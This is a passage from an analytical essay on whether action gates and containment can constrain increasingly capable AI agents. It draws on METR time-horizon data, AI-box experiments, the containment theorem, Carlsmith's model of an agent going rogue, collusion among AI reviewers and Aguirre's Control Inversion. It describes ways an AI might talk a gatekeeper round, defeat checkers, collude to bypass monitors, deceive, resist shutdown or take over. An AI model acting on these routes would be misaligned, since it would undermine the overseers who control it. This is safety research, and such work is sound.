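The measurements are least reliable for the most capable models, which matter most for the upper edge of the window. In version 1.1, METR had 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 170 to 729 minutes. It later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks. According to Faisal, the November update added much longer tasks.

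The choice of tasks and statistical methods also affects the trend. When METR moved to version 1.1, its horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, which made progress look faster. METR reported in March 2026 that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

AISI has similar difficulties. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and it limits how much text each model can process per task. Without this limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The limit keeps the figures comparable over time, but they understate what the models can do.

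### Whether bypass cost and task length share a scale

The formula also assumes that a gate that takes an expert ten times longer to bypass is equivalent to a task that is ten times longer, so an AI's growing time horizon catches up with both at the same rate. Nobody has tested this assumption, and it might be wrong for several reasons.

Some work can be divided among many people or many copies of an AI working at once, so METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task. METR's January 2026 note on the limits of the measure likewise describes a horizon in terms of serial human labour, meaning work that has to be done in order. If the company makes its gate take ten times as much work to pass by using ten times as many separate checks, an agent with enough copies might deal with them all in parallel, and the company would gain much less than 13 months.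 The formula fits better when a gate requires a long sequence of steps that each depend on the one before.

The time gained also depends on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons doubled every 2 to 6 months across science questions, maths contests and software. A tenfold increase in cost would then gain 7 to 20 months. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Misleading an expert who reviews DNA orders has little in common with METR's test tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

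The practice networks AISI used to test models on longer simulated cyberattacks also had no active defences, and AISI says its evidence does not show how the models' abilities would translate to defended systems. An agent facing a gate may need to be far more reliable than 50 per cent, especially if it gets only one attempt. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, although it expects the trend to be similar.

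Most of these differences suggest that a real gate would last longer than the formula implies, at least if the work cannot be divided. If the agent's horizon is much shorter for bypassing gates than for software but doubles at the same rate, the gate fails later, and each tenfold increase in the work needed to bypass it still adds the same 13 months.

If we assume the shared scale, we can estimate how quickly five independent layers would lose their effect. Suppose the agent's odds of beating each layer (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure) rise in proportion to its time horizon. Going from a 30 per cent chance to a 90 per cent chance multiplies the odds by 21, from 3:7 to 9:1. With T = 4, this takes about 18 months, and the chance of beating all five layers rises from 0.24 per cent to 59 per cent. Reaching 99 per cent per layer, and 95 per cent overall, takes another 14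 months.

After that, each doubling roughly halves what the layers still prevent, so their effect shrinks but never reaches zero. This agrees with the gradual reading of the window claim, but only because the assumed curve has that shape. If an agent found a method that beat every layer every time, the effect would drop to zero at once.

### Faster or slower growth

T may not stay constant. If each doubling takes a fraction r of the time the previous one took, n doublings take

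T(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r) months.

Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one is 10 per cent shorter, so r = 0.9. A tenfold increase in cost then adds a delay of 12 months, compared with 13 if every doubling took 4 months. A thousandfold increase adds 26 months, compared with 40. The delay can never exceed 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, however much the company raises the cost. Under faster-than-exponential growth, raising the cost still works for short delays but becomes nearly useless for long ones.

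METR tested this kind of growth on models released up to March 2025 and found that a steady exponential fitted much better. In November 2026, however, METR reported on an 11-week investigation inside the AI company Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If growth in time horizons sped up by the same factor, T would fall from 4 months to about 2.1, and a tenfold increase in cost would give 7 months of delay.

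That last step is only an illustration, because index points are not time horizons. METR's finding also has serious limits. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so readers must rely heavily on METR's judgement. METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. A single jump to a faster rate also differs from doubling times that keep getting shorter, although AI that speeds up AI research could produce both.

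Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the trend in real work is much slower. He points to OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, where the 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. Persuading a reviewer is closer to messy real work. Exploiting a flaw in the gate's software is closer to a benchmark task, because an agent can often tell at once whether its attempt worked. The company's software checks may therefore lose effectiveness at roughly METR's rate, while its human reviewers remain effective for longer.

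### A measured rise in attackers' costs

There is some direct evidence that safeguards can become much harder to defeat. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading AI models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards and more than 7 hours to defeat the second's, about 40 times as long.

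The improvement was uneven. AISI got past the safeguards of every system it tested, and often needed much less time for other kinds of harmful request. Models whose weights anyone can download were particularly hard to protect. More capable models did not reliably have stronger safeguards. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort developers put into their defences.

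By the formula, a 40-fold increase gives a delay of about 21 months when T is 4. This is a very rough guide for AISI's case because the attackers were people, whose own skill does not double every four months, although they could get help from AI. AISI also compared two different models, not one safeguard before and after an improvement. Still, AISI argues that such delays are useful because they give society time to prepare for a capability before malicious users can easily access it.

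The delay in the formula also starts when AI systems could first have managed the old bypass effort, which may already have happened. METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was a little over 5 hours, but Faisal reports that newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If bypass effort and task length can be measured on the same scale, those models could already defeat a gate that takes an expert 7 hours to bypass. To gain 13 months against an agent with a 40-hour horizon, the research company would need a gate that takes an expert about 400 hours to bypass.

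## Older arguments that a superintelligence cannot be confined

The estimates of months gained concern an agent that is still catching up with the gate. Older arguments are about whether guards could confine an AI already far more capable than they are. In most of these arguments, the AI can only exchange messages with its operators. The research company's agent already acts in the world and faces checks at only a few points, so the arguments do not automatically apply to its gate.

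### Guards who think too slowly

The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that people could safely use the results of superhuman machines by constraining the machines with rules or physical confinement. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to their masters, who think a million times more slowly. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner, over some years of his own time, could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free.

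At that ratio, one year for the prisoner is about 32 seconds for the masters. If they spend an eight-hour day considering a piece of advice, the prisoner has more than 900 years to prepare the next one. The masters also have a reason to listen, since they presumably keep the prisoner for advice.

Only part of Vinge's argument applies to a gate. An agent that thinks very fast could spend centuries of its own time on each DNA order, which should make the order more likely to mislead a reviewer. But it could not shorten a compulsory wait or make the company process more orders. Speed of thought therefore raises the chance of success per attempt more than the number of attempts. Current agents are also typically only several times faster than people, far below Vinge's ratio.

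Vinge thought speed was the lesser part of the problem. He called a human-equivalent mind running very fast "weakly superhuman", and doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even after a thousand years. A fast agent of human quality might find any trick that a patient expert could, and a strongly superhuman agent might also find tricks that no expert would. Vinge offered this as an intuition and had no evidence of how often a confined agent's advice would lead to its escape.

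### A guard who can be talked round

A common answer to worries like Vinge's was that a guard can always refuse to let the AI out. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, tested this by playing the AI himself. A volunteer played the gatekeeper and talked to him in a private chat for at least two hours. The volunteer could decide beforehand never to let him out, and Yudkowsky would pay if he failed to get out. He played against Nathan Russell in March for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20.

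Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) report in *The AGI Containment Problem* that Yudkowsky persuaded people playing the gatekeeper to let him out, despite the money at stake, and that others replicated the result. After the second game, Yudkowsky published suggested rules but not the conversations. The rules forbid both players from revealing anything except the outcome unless both agree, so that sceptics cannot read the winning argument and decide that it would not have worked on them. The secrecy also prevents anyone else from judging whether the argument would work outside a game.

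Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He played the AI in both games, and his stated policy was to play only people who advocated boxing and could not imagine an AI persuading them. Later amateur games had mixed results. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reports two wins, one as gatekeeper and one as the AI. The gatekeeper lost in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, and the AI lost in *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*. Players choose whether to take part and whether to report the result, so these games give no usable success rate.

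Some of the rules make the gatekeeper's job harder than a reviewer's at the research company. The gatekeeper decides alone and has to keep talking for the full time. If he asks for a week to think, the game skips ahead a week. If he tests something the AI has given him, the person playing the AI decides how the test turns out. A commenter on the frustrated player's post said he would answer a plausible argument from a real AI by thinking about it overnight and asking other smart people, which the game does not allow. The company can require both before anyone approves an unusual order.

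Other rules make the game harder for the AI. It cannot win by trickery, and even if the gatekeeper accepts its blueprint for a dangerous machine, it has not won until he knowingly and voluntarily lets it out. An agent that wants dangerous DNA needs only to have a reviewer approve one order that looks harmless, which may take much less persuasion than Yudkowsky attempted.

The games are some evidence that a gate relying on one person's judgement is not an absolute barrier, because even a human could sometimes talk his way past one in an evening. They do not show how well a trained reviewer would do with a colleague, a waiting period and a narrow question to answer. Where a gate uses fixed rules, the games apply directly only to the people who maintain the rules, because nobody can argue with the rules themselves.

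### Boxes that are too tight to be useful

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that a truly leakproof system is impossible or pointless. Nobody benefits from having an AI that can't affect anyone outside the system, and if anything useful comes out, the system is not leakproof.

Other authors describe the same trade-off. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) point out that complete isolation, in the extreme case inside a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals), would forgo an AI's enormous potential benefits. Roman Yampolskiy had suggested a less extreme box, in which the AI answers only yes-or-no questions. Babcock and colleagues, including Yampolskiy, accept that restricting an AI to a few multiple-choice answers would severely hamper its usefulness. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would produce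 a clearly inferior machine, and that people would then favour more dangerous competing machines.

An action gate avoids much of this problem because it is not meant to be leakproof. The company checks only three rare kinds of action, so the agent is free to do the rest of its work.

The other half of Chalmers's dilemma applies more strongly to the gate than to a box. The agent sends out research results, software and advice all day without any check, and people act on them. The gate can prevent only harms that require one of the three listed actions. Vinge's point about competition also applies, because a company whose gate refuses too many harmless orders may lose customers to one that has no gate.

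Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom reached a more moderate conclusion in 2012, when they studied an "oracle", an AI that answers questions but does not act. They kept limits on an AI's abilities as a supplement to other safeguards, as Bostrom did again in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Alfonseca and colleagues summarise the book's two classes of method. Capability control limits what an AI can do, for example by boxing it, running it on poor hardware or setting triggers that shut it down. Motivation selection tries to give it acceptable goals. The company's gate is a form of capability control because it restricts the agent's means of acting, as a box does. It also works as a trigger if a refused order leads the company to switch the agent off.

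Bostrom did not expect a box to hold a superintelligence permanently, writing in a line quoted by Carlsmith, "Sooner or later, it will out". But attempts to choose an AI's goals can fail too. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, an AI told to maximise happiness destroys all life on earth and runs fast computer simulations of happy thoughts.

If both methods can fail, each may still reduce the risk that the other leaves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance that an agent's goals are dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, and that a gate would stop half of such agents. The gate then lowers the risk from 10 to 5 per cent. A gate that would stop none of them adds nothing. A gate therefore makes sense as a supplement only if it still has some effect against the agent in question, which the no-effect reading of the window claim denies.

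Carlsmith observes that one form of capability control, limiting an AI's general ability, is unavailable against a superintelligence, which is by definition vastly better than people at all cognitive tasks. Developers can still restrict its surroundings, as a gate does.

### The containment theorem

Of these arguments, only the one by Alfonseca and colleagues has a mathematical proof. The proof relies on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether any given computer program will stop or run forever on any given input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can do this.

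The proof supposes that somebody has a perfect harm checker, Harm(R, D), which always gives a correct answer about whether running program R on input D will harm people. It then derives a contradiction:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Build a new program that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can hurt nobody, and then carries out an action that harms people.
3. The new program reaches the harmful action only if T stops, so it is harmful exactly when T stops.
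4. Give the new program to the checker. Its answer about harm is also an answer about whether T stops.
5. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem. Nothing can do that, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence by assuming that it can simulate any program, that its input can include the input to any program, and that it has at least one way to harm people. They call it containable if some control strategy blocks it when it would do harm and otherwise lets it run. Such a strategy would need the perfect checker, so they conclude that nobody can compute a general solution to containment. Co-author Iyad Rahwan calls the containment algorithm in effect "unusable" in the Max Planck Society's press release about the work, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

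The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge objected that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers have to check particular ones. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. CSER added that developers could in principle build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

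The comparison with mathematics is a good reply to anyone who reads the theorem as proof that no AI can be safe. The suggestion about design is less helpful to the research company, because the company uses its agent partly to write and run new code and would have to give up some of that work to follow the suggestion.

In the 2021 version, Alfonseca and colleagues also conceded that approximate solutions are possible, and that in the best case a checker would have an arbitrarily small but still positive error rate. The preprint by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) has the same theorem without this concession. An error rate of one in a billion would be consistent with the theorem, so the proof rules out perfect containment but does not establish that containment is weak, or how much effort it would take to find the remaining errors.

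### Refusing whatever the gate cannot verify

Alfonseca and colleagues require the control strategy to allow every harmless program. A real gate can instead refuse any program it cannot verify as harmless. The company then loses some harmless work, but it no longer needs a perfect harm checker to keep harmful programs out.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works this out for a gatekeeper that inspects AI-written programs before they run. His example is a rule that a program must never open a safe. Anyone can expose a violation by running the program and watching it open the safe, but he proves that no set of rules based on checkable evidence can certify every safe program.

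One of his test programs goes through the even numbers greater than 2, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is harmless exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or disproved. It passed every test of up to a million steps. A cautious gatekeeper would refuse to run it, even though it is very probably harmless.

According to Pérez-Acle, the gatekeeper needs a checkable list that contains every program it must allow and no forbidden ones. The list can leave out other harmless programs. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, already works this way and rejects any program it cannot prove safe. Gates that require a proof follow the same principle.

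Such lists can reject many permitted programs. Pérez-Acle examined every one of a family of very small model programs and counted how many of the permitted ones a simple list would admit. For a rule against a forbidden action, the share fell from 71.9 per cent for models with three states to 47.3 per cent for those with five. For a rule against revealing a secret, it fell from 35.3 to 10.9 per cent. He used deliberately crude lists, so a better list might admit many more. But a milder trade-off between safety and usefulness remains, because the company can make its gate stricter without isolating the agent completely, but it then turns away more harmless orders.

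His simulations also separate ordinary requests from hostile ones. Among 2.2 million randomly generated programs, 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Watching each program for only eight steps missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, the longest in the set. Watching for at least 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length, so testing worked very well when nobody was trying to defeat it.

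The result was quite different for programs written to defeat a particular checker. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that always answers well before a program's time limit misjudges some program. He tried seven such checkers, and each was wrong about the program built to defeat it at every time limit he tested. A low error rate on ordinary orders is therefore poor evidence of how a checker will perform against an agent that deliberately looks for its errors. These hostile programs were a few hundred characters long, so the limit on checkers does not depend on superintelligence.

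The theorem also matters more for some of the company's gated actions than for others. The gate can block a payment when the agent proposes it, without predicting what the agent's program will do later. Pérez-Acle treats this kind of interception as an alternative to classifying programs in advance. The theorem is more relevant to exported weights, because the recipient could run the model indefinitely and on any input, and no general method could certify every such model as harmless forever. The company can still refuse all exports, or allow only those it has a specific reason to trust. With DNA orders, the company's main difficulty is its limited knowledge of biology rather than computability.

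### Containment that only reduces the risk

Babcock and colleagues argued that less burdensome containment could still reduce the risk. They considered a developer testing a new system that might be as capable as one of the smartest humans, with goals that nobody yet understands. Such a system could cause trouble without being malicious. In their example, an AI trained only to get a high score in a video game might exploit flaws in the game, and then in the computer running it, to raise its score. Testing would help to reveal such behaviour, but might itself be unsafe.

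They classify containment measures by the burden each imposes. Light measures are about as burdensome for a developer as using a software library, medium ones involve noticeable compromises, and heavy ones severely reduce performance or usefulness. In 2016 they thought AI research needed only light measures, but they doubted these would be enough for a system that had shown it could improve itself. A gate on a few rare actions is light or medium by this standard, depending on how many harmless orders it refuses.

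Babcock and colleagues recommend several layers of confinement and intrusion detection, since any single measure might have an unknown flaw. If an AI breaks through one layer, the developers may notice and shut it down before it gets through the next. This reasoning doesn't depend on perfect confinement, so it also applies to the research company's gate. Much of the benefit is lost, however, if nobody notices the break-in.

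Babcock and colleagues do not claim that such a system would contain an AI at every level of capability. They suggest that above some level of intelligence, developers should not allow two-way conversation with an untrusted AI, and that above a still higher level they should handle even its log files with great care. They do not estimate how much risk imperfect containment removes. They show that a safeguard can be useful without being perfect, but how much it helps still depends on how the agent's abilities compare with the layers of containment around it.

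### Plans that humans could not think of or could not recognise

Carlsmith regards superhuman strategies as the main reason people who work on AI alignment have traditionally doubted boxing. His definition covers plans that humans could not think of and plans that they could not recognise as harmful, and either can occur without the other.

An agent might discover a dangerous use for a protein that nobody at the company had thought of. If it has to order the DNA, and an expert can see the danger in the order, a gate that reviews orders can still stop a plan that no human could have produced. If every order looks harmless even to a careful expert, review fails. Carlsmith considers oversight especially useful because recognising a harmful plan in progress is easier than blocking every possible plan in advance.

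However, the company still had to decide in advance which actions to gate. The risk with plans that humans could not think of is therefore mainly that they would use actions the gate does not cover. Plans that humans could not recognise might be wrongly approved even when the gate does cover them.

Defenders can also lose to plans they are able to think of. In a footnote, Carlsmith imagines two equally skilled robbers, one trying to steal a painting from a museum and the other hired to protect it. The defender could have thought of any one of the possible thefts, but there are too many to block, and most look innocent until it is too late. An agent may therefore bypass a gate without being any cleverer than the people who designed it.

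Carlsmith thinks the problem as he frames it would disappear for AI that is less than superintelligent if humans could detect every harmful plan. The other difficulties of oversight, such as expense and delay, would remain. He also expects such systems to have uneven abilities, so some undetectable plans may appear early.

Vinge's prisoner fits this description well, because its masters follow its advice without foreseeing the consequences. Yudkowsky's gatekeeper fits less well, because he knows exactly what he is being asked to do and the AI wins by persuading him to do it. The containment theorem does not fit at all, because it limits what the checker can do even when the program's author is not especially clever.

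If superhuman strategies exist, they support the second step of the window claim, at least where a gate depends on human judgement, but not the third. An agent whose plan no reviewer can recognise may still need a delivery, a month of laboratory work or a supplier's cooperation, and a gate can add to those needs.

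## Whether barriers still matter against strongly superhuman agents

Suppose the research company's agent is strongly superhuman and has a plan that no reviewer would recognise as harmful. It can probably get past the gate, but it will try only if it prefers the plan to carrying on with its work. If the gate could change that preference, the no-effect reading of the window claim, on which the gate makes no difference to such an agent, would be wrong.

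### When a barrier changes an agent's choice

Carlsmith describes going rogue, which means seeking power in harmful and unintended ways, as a choice between an agent's best rogue option and its best alternative. In a simplified version, p is the probability that the rogue plan succeeds, and S, F and C are the values the agent places on success, failure and cooperation. The agent goes rogue if

p·S + (1 − p)·F > C.

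If S = 100, F = 0, C = 60 and p = 0.9 (all numbers in this example are invented), going rogue has an expected value of 90, so the agent goes rogue. If the gate lowers p to 0.5, the expected value falls to 50 and the agent cooperates. The gate has prevented an attempt that would still have had an even chance of success.

The same gate does much less against an agent that is almost certain to succeed. Lowering p from 0.999 to 0.99 reduces the expected value from 99.9 to 99, still far above 60. Neither change affects the choice of an agent that gets almost nothing from cooperating. If C is 1, the company would have to push p below 1 per cent to make cooperation the better choice.

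In general, the agent cooperates once p falls below (C − F)/(S − F). The table shows this threshold when S is 100.

| Value of cooperation (C) | Value of failure (F) | Agent cooperates once p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 60% |
| 60 | −100 | 80% |
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 1 | −100 | 50.5% |

An agent that strongly dislikes failure is easier to discourage, even if it gains little by cooperating. But this dislike hardly matters when success is nearly certain. At p = 0.999, an F of −100 lowers the value of going rogue by only 0.1. Carlsmith also warns developers against deliberately making failure worse for an AI. He thinks threats and punishments would be disturbing if AI systems have morally significant interests, and could lead to extremely destructive conflicts between powerful agents.

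The formula leaves out how the agent feels about the steps in its plan. A barrier might close the routes the agent doesn't mind and leave only routes that involve lying to the company. If the agent disliked lying enough to lower the plan's total value from 90 to 55, it would cooperate even though p was still 0.9. But an agent with a very wide choice of routes can probably find one it doesn't mind.

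A barrier that is too weak by itself can still matter if the company also makes cooperation more attractive. Start again from p = 0.9 and C = 60. If the company only lowers p to 0.8, the agent still goes rogue, because 80 is more than 60. If it only raises C to 85, the agent also goes rogue, because 90 is more than 85. If it does both, the agent cooperates, because 80 is less than 85.

Carlsmith thinks rewards are most promising for weaker AI. If a superintelligence could easily take control, doing so might get it more of whatever the company offered. A smaller reward can also be enough when an agent gets most of what it values from modest resources. If the agent always wants more, the company might have to offer it a large share of the world's resources to change its decision.

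The company will rarely know C. If C is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, with S = 100 and F = 0, the agent goes rogue with probability p, and goes rogue and succeeds with probability p². Lowering p from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the risk of a successful attempt from 81 to 25 per cent, but lowering it from 0.999 to 0.99 cuts that risk only from 99.8 to 98 per cent.

A barrier can therefore change a superintelligence's choice if the agent's motives are at least partly acceptable and the barrier lowers p substantially. Under those conditions, Carlsmith is right that making rogue action harder can matter even when it stays possible. The barrier would also have to be as strong as it looks, because the agent acts on its own estimate of p, and a superintelligence's estimate would probably be accurate. An agent might cooperate only because it expects a better opportunity later, in which case the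 barrier only delays the attempt.

### Defenders that are also superhuman

Human reviewers are unlikely to lower p much against an agent whose plans they cannot recognise. The company might do better with AI defenders. Carlsmith observes that even if an AI is vastly better than people at hacking and persuasion, it still matters how it compares with a group of defending AIs that are weaker than it but better than people.

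A more pessimistic hypothesis is that only a superintelligent agent can stop another one. If so, the company needs defenders that could cause a catastrophe themselves. The defenders might also cooperate with the agent they are meant to stop and help it bypass the barriers. Carlsmith points out that relying on powerful AI agents to check one another is risky even if they don't conspire, because each agent might separately stop following instructions.

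The hypothesis gets some support from *cognitive comparability*, the idea that people can hold power to account only if they can follow what it does. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people can contest an interference only if they can tell when it is arbitrary. A reviewer who can't tell a harmful DNA order from a harmless one is in a similar position.

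But the hypothesis doesn't hold for every kind of safeguard, since even a simple proof checker rejects a superintelligence's false proofs. Carlsmith accepts that defences against a superintelligence will probably need superhuman work, but he argues that people and AI systems that are narrower, less capable or less autonomous could do this work together, without another superintelligent agent.

He separates trusted from untrusted labour, a distinction he takes from earlier research on AI control. Labour is trusted if the company can assume that whoever does it is not scheming against the safeguards. His examples are human work and the work of very weak AI systems such as GPT-4. The work of a second copy of the agent under review is untrusted, because the company cannot rule out scheming. A trusted reviewer may still miss a great deal, since the distinction is about loyalty rather than skill.

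Carlsmith thinks oversight could help a lot against a superintelligence if developers managed to build superhuman review out of trusted labour. Even occasional access to an expensive but trusted superintelligence would be a significant advantage, just as a company benefits from an expert who can look at only a few cases.

Carlsmith is much less hopeful about untrusted labour. The company would use untrusted AI because people cannot recognise the agent's plans, but they would be no better at recognising the AI systems' plan to collude. Precautions might still mean that the systems had to coordinate without communicating and succeed on the first try. He thinks they could help if the aim is only to make going rogue quite a bit harder, but he would not depend on them.

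Testing the defences has the same difficulty. To measure how much the gate lowers p, the company needs attackers who are about as capable as the agent and who try their hardest. An untrusted attacker might hold back. Even if honest attackers fail, the agent may think of a route they missed, so their failure is only limited evidence that the gate is strong.

### Whether superintelligent systems would collude

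In 2022 Eric Drexler, whose earlier proposals Vinge had criticised, argued that people can readily prevent superintelligent systems from colluding. He stresses that his argument assumes no limit on their intelligence. In his view, whether the systems collude depends on how people set them up, including how many there are, how much they differ and what each one knows and does.

This fits Drexler's wider objection to treating advanced AI as a single mind. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) criticises the usual picture of superintelligence as a rational agent with its own goals, which he traces to an idealised model of human decision makers. He later proposed "open agencies", in which AI systems take different roles in a large task under human guidance. At the research company, some systems might suggest experiments and others might check them for dangers, but no system would run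 the whole project.

Differences between the systems matter for the same reason that independence between a gate's layers does. Suppose ten AI reviewers examine a harmful plan, each has a 20 per cent chance of reporting it, and one report is enough to stop it. The chance that none reports the plan is about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰) if they choose independently, but 80 per cent if they are copies that always make the same choice.

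Critics reply that very capable systems would find a way to cooperate if they all did better by cooperating, and that giving them different goals may not prevent this. Two agents that each want control of the world could agree to remove human control and then flip a coin to decide which of them takes over. Each would have a 50 per cent chance of getting everything it wants, which may be better than what it expects under human rule. One would prefer to ruin the deal only if their interests were almost exactly opposed.

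Superintelligent systems might also reach such an agreement without exchanging messages, if each could predict what the others would do. People might be left out because they could not predict this as well. If this is right, the ten reviewers' choices are not independent, and the true figure is closer to 80 per cent than to 11.

Drexler reasonably answers that the critics assume a kind of system without showing that it would exist. A program that checks one claim and then stops may have no long-term goal that collusion could serve. The critics' argument is stronger for a few broad agents with lasting goals than for a large, varied group of systems that each do a limited job. Nobody has been able to test either view on superintelligent systems.

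Another objection to Drexler's work is that dividing AI into separate services either loses the most powerful kind of intelligence or leaves a complete and dangerous agent inside one of them. Drexler replies that this confuses his model of AI services with his argument about collusion, which allows each system to be as intelligent as its designers like. That answers the concern about lost intelligence, but the company would still have to make sure that no single system could cause a catastrophe without help from the others.

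Drexler's position in *AI Prospects* is that people don't have to trust entities smarter than themselves. He shows that collusion is not inevitable, but the company could benefit from this only by replacing its single agent with a more complicated arrangement. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* notes that he leaves open when people might still want agents and how a world with such capable AI could fail. Both questions matter here because a competitor might find a single agent faster and easier to use.

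### Limits that apply at any level of intelligence

A barrier might also keep some effect because no agent is all-powerful. Shlegeris's comment about "moderately superintelligent" models, under *The Case Against AI Control Research*, suggests that control does not stop working as soon as a model outperforms people. He offers no evidence for this in the comment, and the claim concerns agents only somewhat above human level. Even if he is right, a barrier might do nothing against a strongly superhuman agent.

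Physical and mathematical limits apply to stronger agents too. Suppose the company's DNA synthesiser runs only when someone enters a secret key of 128 random bits. An agent that tried a billion billion keys every second would need about 11 trillion years to try all 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible keys. Greater intelligence does not make guessing practical unless the encryption has a flaw that allows a shortcut.

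Information also limits what an agent can do. Suppose an agent has 1,000 candidate protein designs, all equally likely to work given what it knows, and each laboratory test can rule out half of those that remain. It needs about ten test results to find the right one, since log₂ 1,000 is roughly 10. However well it reasons, the agent cannot get more than one bit from a yes-or-no answer. If the tests must be done in sequence and each requires a week of cell growth, the work takes ten weeks.

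Because of these limits, the agent has to take steps that the gate covers. Running the tests in parallel might cut the time from ten weeks to one, but the agent would need more equipment and materials, and the gate covers large payments and DNA orders.

This argument has a weakness, because each limit applies only to a particular route. An agent that cannot guess the key might persuade an employee to enter it. An agent that knows much more biology might start with four plausible designs instead of 1,000 and need only two tests. A plan that uses neither DNA nor laboratories would avoid both limits. To show that the gate still matters, the company would have to show that every good route runs into some limit that the gate makes worse, but it cannot list routes that nobody has thought of.

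Because of these limits, some costs have a minimum that no agent can reduce. This rules out one argument for the no-effect reading, that enough intelligence makes every cost vanish. Whether the minimum is high enough to prevent a catastrophe, or even delay one by more than a few weeks, depends on the agent's other options.

### The case that control fails anyway

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. They do not claim to know how, but they think people can predict the result of a contest without predicting the moves, as when an ordinary player faces the best chess program. On their view, listing obstacles is a poor reply because the superintelligence would be better than anyone else at finding ways around them.

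The chess comparison is persuasive about who has the advantage, but it also shows that a handicap can matter. A grandmaster with plenty of time can beat a far stronger program that starts without its queen. A barrier might similarly handicap an agent by restricting its money, equipment or time. However, both sides in chess know all the rules. If the agent knows about possibilities that its opponents do not, it has an advantage missing from chess, which again favours Yudkowsky and Soares.

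They also doubt that developers can give a superintelligence the goals they intend. If they are right, the agent may place almost no value on cooperating, as in the example with C = 1. The gate could then help only by blocking the attempt, which it would rarely do if the attempt were almost certain to succeed. Their argument is therefore strongest against the hope that barriers will improve a superintelligence's incentives. It is weaker against defences that use other superhuman systems, because the comparison with a lone human player no longer applies.

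*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that once someone activates a superintelligence without solving alignment, nobody can regain control of it or change its goals. This makes repeated attempts especially dangerous, because a single success would be permanent.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* supports the pessimists with historical analogies. It argues that a large strategic advantage can make formal checks practically irrelevant, because a more capable newcomer tends to reshape its surroundings to suit itself. The research company's approval rules would mean little if the agent came to control the company. But those rules would have to work earlier, while the agent still needed the weaker side's approval for its first steps, and the analogies are less informative about that stage.

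In *Control Inversion* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre makes the most detailed case that control would fail. He defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that people could not keep this level of control over a superintelligence, partly because control is adversarial and the AI would be faster and better at strategy.

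He thinks control would fail even if the AI had good aims. He compares the situation to a human chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the speed of his rapidly growing company, so that a year of its work feels to him like about a week. Even loyal employees would have to make most decisions without him, and he would struggle to understand the few they brought to him. Similarly, a reviewer at the research company might still be able to refuse any DNA order but have no good basis for deciding which ones to refuse.

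Aguirre's argument does not show that barriers would have no effect, because a company without meaningful control could still face a lower risk with a gate than without one. The gate lets people override the agent on three kinds of action. It falls well short of Aguirre's standard because it does not help people understand the agent or change its goals, but it could still stop some harmful payments. Aguirre also cites signs of deception and resistance to shutdown in current systems, which are reasons to worry about an agent's motives but do not show how well a barrier would hold against a superintelligence.

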